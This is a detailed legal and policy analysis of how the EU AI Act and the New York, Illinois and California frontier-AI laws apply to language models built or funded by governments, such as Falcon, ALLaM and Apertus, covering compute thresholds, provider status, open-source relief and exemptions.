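Better data can reduce the compute a model needs. DatologyAI trained models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on a trillion carefully selected tokens each. It reports that they matched or beat established open models on multilingual tests while using 4 to 10 times less training compute. In one comparison, its 3B model used 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP and outperformed Liquid AI's 1.2B model, which had used 1.9 × 10^23. DatologyAI's model is far below the Commission's compute criterion for a general-purpose model, even though it outperformed one that exceeds it.

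The comparison somewhat overstates DatologyAI's advantage. Liquid AI trained its very small model on 28 trillion tokens, an inefficient use of training compute that developers usually accept because small models are cheap to run. DatologyAI also sells data curation and ran the tests itself, on base models without post-training. A tenfold saving is probably too much to expect in general, but other evidence also points to some saving. Hernández-Cano and colleagues, who were not selling a product, found that their changes to model design and training method improved efficiency by 30 to 40 per cent in trials with smaller models.

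The capability of state models does not closely follow the compute used to train them. Apertus 70B used about twice as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, yet EPFL acknowledges in its report that fully open models such as Apertus still trail open-weight ones in capability. The Swiss team left out data whose owners objected, and about 40 per cent of its pre-training data was in languages other than English. These choices served the team's public aims but may have lowered the model's scores on standard tests. Within the Apertus 1.5 family, the 8B model scored 1.32 per cent on an extremely hard translation test in more than 100 languages, while the 70B model, with about eight times the compute, scored 0.66 per cent.

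Specialisation has a similar effect. HUMAIN's model card gives ALLaM 7B an average of 64.4 on a set of Arabic tests, against 58.3 for a version of Jais with 70 billion parameters. In English, Jais leads by 53.5 to 46.9. SDAIA's team ran these evaluations and wrote some of the tests, so the exact margin deserves little weight. Still, the pattern is what one would expect when a developer devotes a small budget to one purpose. For a government, that purpose could also be code-breaking or surveillance, and a general compute threshold would not distinguish between these purposes.

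Training compute also leaves out the computation a model performs in use. Apertus 1.5 has a "thinking" mode, in which it writes out intermediate reasoning before answering. EPFL reports that this raises the 8B model's mathematics scores by up to 20 points. Both modes use the same weights, so the figure a regulator compares with a threshold doesn't change. A state with a large public computer could run many copies of a modest model indefinitely without any of that computation counting towards a training threshold.

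Compute is still useful as a first filter. A regulator can estimate it from a few numbers, and a model trained with 10^23 FLOP is less likely to be dangerous than one trained with 10^26 FLOP using the same methods in the same year. The comparison is weaker across years, because methods improve while the statutory threshold stays fixed. If a developer could make training five times as efficient, half the maximum gain DatologyAI reports, Apertus's compute budget could match a run that used to take more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP. With the full tenfold gain, a British start-up's million GPU-hours could match an older 10^25 FLOP run, even though that allocation is too small to reach the threshold.

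## The EU AI Act: when a public body is a provider, and when it is exempt

Under the EU AI Act, the makers of the state-built models with a usable compute estimate would have only the ordinary duties, such as publishing a summary of the training data, and not the heavier ones for systemic risk. Whether the Act applies at all depends on whether the model is general-purpose, whether the public body is its provider, whether the body has placed it on the EU market, and whether an exemption covers the case, and state ownership makes little difference to the answers.

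The AI Act is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it in July 2026. The scope and definitions used here follow the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*. The European Commission, which alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, explains its reading of them in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

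The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A system is a working product, such as a chatbot or a tool for screening benefit claims, and it usually has a model inside it. Several exemptions mention only systems.

### Which models are general-purpose

Article 3 defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from text. A narrow model above this threshold can still fall outside the category, and an unusually versatile one below it can fall inside.

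ALLaM, Falcon and Apertus are language models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, and nobody could plausibly call them narrow. Some other models from the same developers and machines are narrower. The Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech, which it does not consider general-purpose. Falcon ASR, the Technology Innovation Institute's speech model, closely resembles this example. Pleiades 2, which a start-up trained on biological data using Isambard-AI, would also not be general-purpose if it cannot generate language, images or video.

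UK-LLM's Caernarfon 3B is a harder case. Its training probably used less than 10^23 FLOP, but a recital (an explanatory paragraph in the Act's preamble) treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general enough. A footnote in the guidelines suggests that the Commission would not apply the Act's provider obligations to such a model. After a public consultation, the Commission revised its compute figure and dropped several smaller models from its reference list. Academic groups and research non-profits had trained these models purely for research, so the Commission considered them unrepresentative of what the Act should cover.

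### Which body is the provider

Article 3 defines a provider as anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and markets it under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. A provider can be "a natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body", which covers a Saudi public authority, a Swiss university, an Abu Dhabi research institute and a company owned by a sovereign wealth fund. Under Article 2, the provider may be established inside or outside the EU. A government therefore cannot avoid this definition by moving a model from a ministry to a company, or the reverse.

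It is hard to tell which of the bodies behind Apertus is the provider. When a consortium has a model developed and places it on the market, the European Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider, though it may decide that the consortium itself is. Apertus has no obvious coordinator. ETH Zurich runs the computing centre but leads the project jointly with EPFL, and the model carries the name of the Swiss AI Initiative. The term "other body" probably covers the initiative even if it is not a legal person, but the Commission would find it easier to deal with a university. ETH Zurich and EPFL could remove the doubt by naming one of themselves as the provider.

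humain-m3 raises the question of what it means to "have a model developed". In one of the Commission's scenarios, an organisation commissions a model from another and places it on the market, and the organisation that commissioned it is the provider. That would make HUMAIN the provider if it offers humain-m3 in the EU, although MiniMax did the training. But the Commission also treats whatever a provider does to a model after the main pre-training run as further development of the same model. humain-m3 is MiniMax's own M3 with more training, so one could argue that there is a single model and MiniMax is its provider.

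HUMAIN is more likely to be the provider, because MiniMax did the extra training for HUMAIN and the legal definition of a provider depends partly on whose name is on the product. The contract could still change this. When it is unclear who has modified a model, the Commission takes into account who controls the weights, and humain-m3's weights were to be released under MiniMax's licence.

Neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who now has the provider's duties for ALLaM 7B, which SDAIA's centre published before HUMAIN took over the project. "Placing on the market" means making a model available in the EU for the first time, which happens only once. On a literal reading, SDAIA is therefore still the provider, even though it has handed the model over. HUMAIN now hosts the weights but has no clear role, because the Act's categories of importer and distributor apply only to AI systems. The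 sensible reading is that the duties moved with the project, since only HUMAIN can now keep the model's documents up to date.

### Has the model reached the EU market?

A developer makes a model available on the EU market when it supplies the model for distribution or use there "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not it charges. The European Commission's examples include uploading weights to a public repository, opening an API, offering the model through a cloud service, and building it into a web chatbot or mobile app. A company that hosts a model in its repository, as Hugging Face does with Falcon, does not become the model's provider.

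A large state model can stay outside the Act because it is not supplied in the EU, as with ALLaM 34B. HUMAIN launched the model in a chat application for users in Saudi Arabia and did not publish the weights. As long as no one in the EU can obtain the model or a product built on it, HUMAIN has no obligations under Articles 53 to 55. If HUMAIN supplied the model to a company outside the EU, and that company put it into a product for the EU market, the Commission would regard HUMAIN as the model's provider. If HUMAIN had clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU, the company selling the product would be the provider instead.

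It is not obvious whether a public institution acts commercially when it offers a model as a free download. On this point, the guidelines refer to the Blue Guide, the Commission's manual on EU product law. Under the Blue Guide, a non-profit body can act commercially if it supplies products in a business-like setting, and authorities should consider how regularly it does so and what it intends. Falcon fits that description well because the Abu Dhabi research council's investment arm offered to back businesses built on the model.

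Apertus is a harder case to classify. Its developers are universities, charge nothing and say they do not want to compete with private companies. The Commission's footnote about academic models also helps them. But they have released more than one version, plan another for 2027, permit commercial use and want organisations to build services on the model. That looks more like running a product than sharing a research result, so the Commission would probably treat Apertus as placed on the market. The Swiss team seems to accept this, since it has published the training summary that the Act requires from providers.

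A ministry that published a model once, free to the public, would be better placed than either to argue that it was not acting commercially. No court has yet decided how much business-like behaviour counts as commercial activity.

### The duties, and when they start

Articles 52 to 55 set two levels of duty. An open-source release lifts some of the lower ones.

| Duty | Article | Who owes it | Lifted for open-source models? |
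|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | 53(1)(a) | All providers | Yes |
| Give documentation to those who build on the model | 53(1)(b) | All providers | Yes |
| Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law | 53(1)(c) | All providers | No |
| Publish a summary of the training content | 53(1)(d) | All providers | No |
| Appoint a representative in the EU before release | 54 | Providers outside the EU | Yes |
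| Notify the Commission within two weeks | 52 | Providers of systemic-risk models | No |
| Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model and its hardware | 55 | Providers of systemic-risk models | No |

If a model carries systemic risk, its provider cannot use the open-source exemption and must meet every obligation in the table. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), providers of the most advanced models must address cybersecurity risks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights.

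The duties began on 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not punish breaches. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models and require a provider to withdraw one, and the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

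Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. These include Falcon 40B, Falcon 180B, ALLaM 7B and Falcon-H1-34B (released in May 2025). Apertus came out in September 2025, so it has had no grace period.

The European Commission extends the grace period to a model's "entire lifecycle", which begins with the main pre-training run and includes everything the provider later builds on it. If the Abu Dhabi institute made Falcon-Emirati by further training Falcon-H1, it could argue that a model released in October 2026 need not comply until August 2027. The loophole, which closes on that date, gives a developer that keeps building on an old base more time to comply than one that starts again.

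The Digital Omnibus did not change Articles 53 to 55 or the definition of provider. It removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice for model providers general legal force, so these codes remain a voluntary way of showing compliance. It also extended the AI Office's exclusive authority to many AI systems whose maker belongs to the same corporate group as the provider of the underlying model. These could include HUMAIN Chat if HUMAIN brought it to Europe. The best-known change, a delay to the rules for high-risk systems, does not affect models as such.

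### Approaching the systemic-risk threshold

The European Commission's guidelines on counting compute matter most to the Swiss team, whose 70B model is the closest to the 10^25 threshold. The total includes the compute used to produce any existing weights that the developer starts from, and the compute used to generate synthetic training data unless that data is public. It excludes failed experiments and safety evaluations. Every operation counts equally whatever its numerical precision, so switching to a faster 8-bit format saves time but does not lower the total.

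If Cosine built Lumen Sovereign by enlarging another developer's trained model, the rule on existing weights requires it to count that developer's compute as well as its own toward the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

Providers may use estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent. Adding 30 per cent to the higher estimate for Apertus 1.5 70B, 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, gives 9.9 × 10^24, which is just under the threshold. A provider must make its estimate before the main pre-training run starts and then track the total. If it learns that the model will cross the threshold, it must notify the Commission within two weeks, even if training is still under way.

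Crossing the threshold creates only a presumption. The provider can submit evidence that its model does not match the most advanced ones, and the Commission does not treat "most advanced" as a fixed level. A future Apertus that crossed 10^25 through small updates would have a strong case, because its developers acknowledge that it trails open-weight rivals, and those rivals keep improving. The university would still owe the heavier duties until the Commission accepted its argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and this could include a small state model.

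### Open-source relief and Falcon's licences

To qualify for the relief, a provider must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the provider must not make money from access to it. The provider can still sell optional support. The European Commission treats requiring users' personal data much like charging them, unless the provider needs the data strictly for security. A public institute that makes users fill in a registration form before downloading the weights could therefore lose the relief, even if it charges nothing.

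The Technology Innovation Institute first offered Falcon 40B in May 2023 under its own licence, which required commercial users to pay a 10 per cent royalty on revenue above $1 million. The Commission counts free academic use combined with payment for commercial or large-scale use as monetisation, so the royalty would have disqualified the model from the relief. Within days the institute dropped the royalty and adopted the Apache 2.0 licence, which meets the conditions.

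The institute released Falcon 180B that September on different terms. Companies could use the model, but anyone needed separate permission to offer it to others as a hosted service. Under the Commission's guidance, a model does not qualify for the open-source exemption if specific uses require a separate commercial licence. Falcon 180B is therefore not exempt on this ground, even though its weights are available to download.

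For most later models, including Falcon-H1, the institute has used a licence modelled on Apache 2.0 with an acceptable-use policy attached. One paragraph of the guidelines allows no restrictions on use beyond requiring credit and similar terms for copies, but a later one accepts safety terms that prohibit uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the terms are proportionate and do not target particular groups. A ban on exploiting children would meet those conditions, but the policy for Falcon 180B also prohibits defamation and harassment, and a term like that may be too broad to count as a safety measure. The later licences probably qualify, though the institute cannot be sure, because the Commission has little reason to penalise a developer for forbidding conduct that is mostly illegal anyway.

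If the relief does not apply, the institute must appoint a representative in the EU whom the Commission can contact. If it does apply, a foreign state developer that publishes openly needs no local contact, and the Commission must write to the institute in Abu Dhabi. Apertus qualifies because it is released under the Apache 2.0 licence, so the Swiss partners do not need a representative as long as the model stays below the systemic-risk level.

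Models built on Llama 2 are subject to Meta's licence, which requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request separate permission. Under the guidelines, a limit based on user numbers disqualifies a model from the exemption. SDAIA's early ALLaM models started from Llama 2, and offering them for free would not remove that term. The Welsh model does not currently qualify because its developers offer access through an API and do not release the weights.

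### When adapting a model makes a new provider

Many public bodies adapt a model that somebody else trained. The European Commission considers such a body the provider of the modified model if the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. The Commission's *General FAQ* confirms this threshold and describes it as high enough that most developers who fine-tune models do not become providers. The new provider's duties cover only the modification, so its training summary, for example, need only describe the data it added.

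If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the Commission instead uses a threshold of a third of 10^23 FLOP, or a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model carries systemic risk. The first threshold is low for a large model, since training 70 billion parameters on 80 billion tokens would exceed it.

When a developer continues training a model without changing its size, the number of parameters cancels out and the test compares only token counts. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, so SDAIA would have become a provider after training it on about 670 billion more. SDAIA's centre trained its own 7B model on 1.2 trillion mixed Arabic and English tokens in a second stage. The table shows the result if the versions built on Llama 2 had used the same amount, and gives an estimate for the larger Welsh model.

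| Original model | Original compute (FLOP) | One third | Added compute (FLOP) | Above a third? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8.4 × 10^22 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 5.0 × 10^22 with 1.2 trillion tokens | Yes |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.6 × 10^23 | 5.2 × 10^22 | 9.4 × 10^22 with 1.2 trillion tokens | Yes |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.4 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 5.0 × 10^23 with 1.2 trillion tokens | Yes |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.4 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^23 with 600 billion tokens | No |
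| Llama behind NVIDIA's 49B model | About 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^24 | About 1.8 × 10^22 | No |

SDAIA would be a provider at every model size if it trained on 1.2 trillion additional tokens. If it used half as many, it would fall just short of the threshold, and Meta would be the only provider of a model that the Saudi state presented as its own. Developers often train their largest models on fewer additional tokens, because each token takes more compute, so models in the same family could easily have different providers.

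The smallest version was built on Llama 2 7B, which used less than 10^23 FLOP and so was not a general-purpose model by the Commission's criterion. Training on another 1.2 trillion tokens would bring the combined total to about 1.3 × 10^23. SDAIA would then have turned an unregulated model into a regulated one, and it would be hard to name anyone else as the provider.

The compute used to tune the Welsh model is far below the threshold at which the UK-LLM team would become a provider. Assuming 2,000 tokens for each of the team's 30 million or so translated entries and one pass through the data, tuning the 49B model took about 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP. NVIDIA derived that model from a 70-billion-parameter Llama, which Meta had trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the team's compute is under 1 per cent of the threshold. Even half a million GPU-hours, roughly the total for UK-LLM's research programme,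 would reach only about a quarter of it. The smaller 9B model took still less compute to tune, and the same conclusion very likely applies to it.

Under EU law, NVIDIA probably remains the provider of the model that a British prime minister announced as a national achievement. University College London or Nscale might become the provider of an AI system built on it, but they would not have the duties in Articles 53 to 55. This division of responsibility is reasonable because NVIDIA knows far more about the original training data than a university in London or Bangor does.

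humain-m3 probably stays under a third as well. A trillion extra tokens would exceed that share only if MiniMax had trained M3 on fewer than 3 trillion, and models of that size usually see many more. If HUMAIN were only a modifier, it would not be the provider. It becomes one only as the client that had the model developed, so the result depends on how the Commission describes HUMAIN's contract with MiniMax.

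### Military, defence and national security

Article 2(3) leaves EU member states' competence over national security untouched, whatever type of organisation they entrust with the work. A French or Polish defence ministry can rely on it, and so can a private contractor carrying out a national security task for such a ministry. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Switzerland and Britain cannot, because they are not member states.

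The same paragraph exempts AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exemption applies to any government or company, but the word "exclusively" makes it narrow. Cosine wants to sell Lumen Sovereign to banks as well as defence contractors, so the product as a whole could not qualify, although a separate version for the armed forces might.

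The military exemption mentions only AI systems, while the two research exemptions in the same article mention "AI systems or AI models". On a strict reading, a contractor that sold a general-purpose model to an EU country's army would have to publish a summary of its training data, even if the army used the model only for classified work. Lawmakers are very unlikely to have intended that. The gap matters less than it seems, because the member state could invoke its competence over national security, which is not limited to AI systems. A model that a Gulf government trains for its own forces never reaches the EU market, so its developer does not need an exemption.

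### Foreign authorities and police cooperation

Article 2(4) is the only exemption written for foreign governments. It covers public authorities of countries outside the EU, and international organisations, when they use AI systems under agreements for law enforcement or judicial cooperation with the EU or its member states. They must provide adequate safeguards for fundamental rights. Because the exemption covers only the use of systems, SDAIA and the Technology Innovation Institute cannot rely on it when they publish models.

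The exemption suggests, however, that the Act covers other foreign public bodies. Lawmakers would not have needed to exempt a few foreign authorities, or to attach conditions, if they had thought that all such authorities were outside the Act. The provision also describes the bodies it exempts as "falling within the scope of this Regulation pursuant to paragraph 1", which extends the Act to providers established outside the EU.

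One can read the exemption more narrowly. Paragraph 1 also covers foreign organisations that use AI systems whose output reaches the EU. A foreign police force that shared face-recognition matches with a European one could fall under that rule without supplying any product. Perhaps the drafters only wanted to keep the Act from obstructing police cooperation. In that case, we can infer from the exemption that foreign authorities can be covered as users, but not whether they can be providers. International law also limits one state's authority over another, so EU lawmakers would arguably have been more explicit if they had meant to regulate other states.

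The broader reading is still better. The definition of provider includes a "public authority" without requiring it to belong to a member state, and Article 2 applies to providers wherever they are established. Those two provisions would be enough even without the exemption for police cooperation. The argument from international law mainly concerns whether the Commission can enforce a duty against a foreign state, not whether the duty exists. That argument is also at its weakest here, because a body has to act commercially before it can place a model on the market.

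### Research and work before release

Article 2(6) is one of two exemptions that protect research. It covers AI systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". The exemption depends on the model's purpose, so a research institute's models do not qualify automatically. A model that a university trained to study how language models learn, and used for nothing else, would qualify. Falcon would not, because its owner wanted businesses to grow out of it. Apertus would not qualify either, even though professors lead the project, because the canton of Ticino already uses it to translate government documents.

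Article 2(8) excludes from the Act any research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exclusion. These provisions matter more to state developers than the military exemption does, because they cover anyone who trains a model and keeps it private.

The AI Act regulates products on sale or on offer and does not limit training. This fits awkwardly with the rule that a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross 10^25 FLOP, which can happen during training. The two are consistent if the duty to notify applies only to a developer that intends to release the model in the EU. The European Commission appears to read the Act this way, since it describes providers that plan to place a model on the market. On this reading, a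 government could train a model well above 10^25 FLOP for its own use without ever notifying the Commission.

### One model, from publication to defence

Several of these rules can apply to a single model. Suppose a government institute trains a language model with 7 × 10^24 FLOP and publishes the weights under Apache 2.0. The Act does not apply during training. If the institute acts commercially in publishing the model, it becomes a provider and must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. This holds whether the institute is inside or outside the EU.

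Suppose a ministry in the same country then starts using the model internally. The institute keeps its duties because the model has already been on the market. The ministry is a "deployer", an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, and its obligations depend on the task. It would have few for a tool that helps officials draft letters. In an EU country, a tool that helps decide who receives welfare benefits would count as high-risk. After the Digital Omnibus, the main rules for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027, and older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

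The case changes if the institute never published the model and only the ministry used it. The European Commission counts a model as placed on the market if an organisation uses it in internal processes that are essential for serving third parties or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A French benefits model would meet that description, while a Saudi one normally would not. But the Commission's interpretation is hard to reconcile with the text of the Act, which requires someone to supply the model in the course of a commercial activity. A ministry that decides claims with its own model has not supplied it to anyone and does not sell anything, so a court might well side with the ministry. The rules for high-risk systems would still protect the claimants, because those rules also apply when an organisation puts a system into service for its own use.

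Finally, the defence ministry adapts the published model for intelligence work. The adapted system is exempt if it has no civilian use, and the institute's duties for the public version continue. If the institute adapted the model itself, the secret version would count as part of the same model under the Commission's broad view of a lifecycle, and its training compute would in principle count towards the 10^25 threshold. An EU government could refuse to disclose that compute on national security grounds. A non-EU government could not refuse on those grounds, but the Commission would have no practical way of learning that the secret version existed.

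## Laws outside the EU: who counts as a regulated developer

The EU's definition of a provider expressly includes public authorities. New York and Illinois regulate only nongovernmental bodies, so a ministry that trained a frontier model would have no obligations under their laws. California's law does not make clear whether it covers government bodies. South Korea lists state agencies among the bodies it regulates, while in China, coverage depends on whether an organisation offers a service to the public. The governments behind Falcon, ALLaM, Apertus and the British models have no binding rules written specifically for foundation models.

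Nobody has yet had to apply the American definitions to a state developer, because these laws start at 10^26 FLOP, about thirteen times the highest compute estimate for any state developer's model. The definitions will matter only if a government uses far more computing power for one model than the Swiss used for Apertus.

### New York and Illinois leave governments out

The American state laws define a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained, or started to train, a "frontier model", which is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A government that trains such a model is therefore a frontier developer only if it counts as a "person".

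The definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists individuals, firms, partnerships, joint ventures, companies, corporations and several other forms, and ends with "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". The definition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) ends the same way. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026, according to ISACo's *Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Legislation* (2026). New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). In Illinois, the largest developers must file disclosure statements from that date, and must publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor from 1 January 2028.

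SDAIA, the Saudi authority that first developed ALLaM, falls outside both definitions because it is a government body. The Technology Innovation Institute, which makes Falcon, probably does too, because it belongs to an Abu Dhabi government council. ETH Zurich and EPFL are federal institutions under Swiss public law, so they are governmental on any ordinary reading. If they trained a frontier model together, a prosecutor might call them a "group of persons acting in concert", but each member of such a group has to be a person.

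HUMAIN is harder to classify. It is a company, and both definitions list companies by name. But "any other nongovernmental organization" implies that everything listed before it is also nongovernmental, and a sovereign wealth fund owns HUMAIN and the Crown Prince chairs it. Its lawyers could argue that it is a governmental organisation in corporate form. The argument would probably fail, since American courts normally treat a state-owned corporation as legally separate from the state. It would also be awkward for a company that plans to list its shares in New York.

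If a model that HUMAIN commissioned, like humain-m3, passed 10^26 FLOP, MiniMax would be a developer because it did the training. HUMAIN might also be one, since the definition includes a person who "initiated the training". Lawmakers probably chose those words to cover a developer whose training run is still under way, not a client. But the definition doesn't limit a model to one developer, so an attorney general could pursue both companies.

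These laws also apply earlier than the EU AI Act does. They cover a developer once it starts training a frontier model, even if it never releases the model, and they require the largest developers to report on the risks of using their models internally. They would therefore apply to a secret model if a private company trained it. New York's act covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, but publishing weights that New Yorkers can download would probably meet that requirement.

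### California does not define "person"

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026 and was the model for the other two laws. It also defines a frontier developer as a "person" who trains a frontier model, but it does not define "person" and lacks the nongovernmental limit found in the New York and Illinois laws.

Under California law, general words in a statute traditionally do not include government agencies unless the legislature expressly includes them. Under a later exception, agencies are excluded only if including them would infringe the government's sovereign powers. The Supreme Court of California set out these rules in *Wells v. One2One Learning* (2006), a case about internet-based schools accused of claiming public money for teaching they did not provide. The court treated the exception as an aid to interpretation, which cannot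 override other evidence of what the legislature intended.

Applying that rule, the court decided that public school districts were not "persons" subject to suit under the state's False Claims Act. The act's definition listed only forms typical of private bodies, and the act mentioned government entities separately. Legislators had removed public agencies from an early draft. The court also thought making school districts pay triple damages would interfere with the state's duty to educate children. Charter schools, which are publicly funded but have their own operators, were "persons" under the act even though they are part of the public school system.

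SB 53 contains some of the same clues. Its findings refer to "companies" and "industry". It lists "governmental entities" separately from industry and academics among those to consult about changes to the definitions. It also provides for contracts between a federal body and a frontier developer, which suggests that the two are normally different.

Other parts of the *Wells* reasoning apply less well to SB 53. The act has no list of private forms of organization, and its duties are light for a body able to pay for a 10^26 FLOP run. Publishing a report on a model would hardly stop a public university from teaching. Courts must interpret SB 53 liberally, but the same was true of the False Claims Act, and the school districts still fell outside it.

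SB 53 probably does not apply to California's own agencies. Whether it applies to a foreign government institute is less certain, because *Wells* was about protecting California's own public services and budgets. The US Supreme Court also allowed India to sue as a "person" under federal antitrust law in 1978, although being able to sue under a statute is not the same as having duties under it. A state-owned company such as HUMAIN would almost certainly be covered, much as the charter schools were in *Wells*.

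The laws in all three states may be worded with companies in mind because of an assumption about cost. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argued that training runs would soon cost billions of dollars, so regulating them would mean regulating 5 to 10 very large companies. No university or start-up could raise that much. But Belfield acknowledges that the richest states could, and discusses national projects as an alternative to corporate ones. If cost is the reason only a few companies need regulating, then governments that could fund such training runs need regulating too.

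### How the $500 million test treats a public budget

All three laws have a higher tier for "large frontier developers", whose gross revenues, combined with those of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| Duty | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a new model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
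| Avoid false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Report regularly on risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Hire an independent auditor each year | No | Illinois only |
| Pay a civil penalty for breaking these rules | No | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois |

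As the last row shows, a developer below the revenue threshold has duties but faces no civil penalty for ignoring them. In California, however, its employees can sue if it punishes them for reporting a danger, according to the full text of the act in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

Whether a government-funded developer is "large" depends on what "gross revenues" means, and none of the three laws defines the term. Suppose a state institute receives $1 billion a year from its government and gives its models away. In commercial usage, revenue is what an organisation earns from its customers, so the institute has none. But public bodies' accounts often record government funding as revenue, which would put the institute at twice the threshold. ETH Zurich has an income of around 2 billion Swiss francs a year, mostly from the federal budget. It would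 be far above the threshold if that funding counted and much closer to it if only its other income did.

The commercial meaning is more natural in a business statute, but under it, oddly, an institute could spend more on training than most companies and still count as a small developer.

New York's original test would have avoided this. It covered developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to the law firm Cooley's commentary *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). At the efficiency of the Apertus run, 10^26 FLOP takes about 89 million GPU-hours, so the institute would pass $100 million if each hour cost more than about $1.12. Cloud companies generally charge more than that for a chip of this class. The old test would therefore have counted almost any developer of a frontier model as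 large, whether its money was public or private. Legislators replaced it with California's revenue test for the sake of consistency.

The rule on affiliates can produce the opposite problem. An affiliate is a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer. The Public Investment Fund owns HUMAIN and holds a majority of the telecoms company stc, so the two companies are under common control. Because stc's yearly revenue is many times $500 million, HUMAIN would be a large developer even in a year when it sold nothing. The fund is arguably governmental and so may not be a "person" in New York, but that would not matter much, because the definition does not require the common controller to be a person.

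If California treated the Technology Innovation Institute as a person, similar logic would apply in Abu Dhabi, whose government owns the oil company ADNOC. The emirate's oil revenue would then make the institute a large AI developer, even though the institute has no sales. A court might hesitate to treat an entire government as one corporate group, but if it refused, it would have to explain why "common control" does not have its ordinary meaning.

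California can correct this without waiting for a lawsuit. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. One of its tasks is to ensure that "large frontier developer" applies to "well-resourced" developers, a description that fits an institute with a large public budget. The expert group behind the law had already recommended this kind of review in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which advised lawmakers to choose thresholds that serve a clear goal and to replace the measure itself, not only the number, when it stops doing so. Total spending on compute, or the larger of revenue and budget, would be a reasonable replacement.

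New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement. A privately held company must list everyone with a stake of at least 5 per cent, and it must file again whenever a frontier model changes owners. If HUMAIN were covered, the state would get a formal record of its owners and of any later transfer like the one that moved ALLaM from SDAIA to HUMAIN. A government institute outside the definition would not have to file.

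### Universities, laboratories and public machines

New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent" that they do academic research on AI models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that California has no such exemption. The operative sections of the Illinois act don't have one either. New York's exemption would not cover ETH Zurich or University College London because they are not in the state, but ETH Zurich would not need it if it counts as governmental.

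Because of these differences, three universities could train the same 10^26 FLOP model for research and have different legal obligations. Columbia University, a private institution in New York, would be exempt. The University of Chicago, also private, would be a frontier developer in Illinois, and probably a large one, since its revenue is in the billions of dollars. The public University of Illinois would fall outside the definition because it is a governmental body. Only the University of Chicago would have to publish its safety plans and pay an auditor, and differences in risk cannot explain this because all three would be doing the same work.

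New York also exempts the Empire AI Consortium by name. The consortium's public and private universities share a supercomputer that the state helps fund, so it is New York's nearest equivalent to Isambard-AI. Unlike the universities' exemption, this one is not limited to academic research. It covers only the consortium, so a start-up that trained a frontier model on the machine would still be a developer, as Cosine would be if it trained one on a public machine in Britain.

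California's SB 53 provides for a consortium to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would preferably be part of the University of California. The work can begin only after the legislature funds it. The act also contains the rules for developers, but it does not specify who would be the developer of a model trained on CalCompute.

Many American national laboratories belong to the federal government but have private operators. The Department of Energy owns Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, and a company set up by the University of Chicago runs it. If Argonne trained a frontier model, Illinois could argue that the operating company was the developer and therefore a "person". California's act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract, which would give an operator in that state some protection. Federal law would also limit any state's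 power to regulate work done for the US government.

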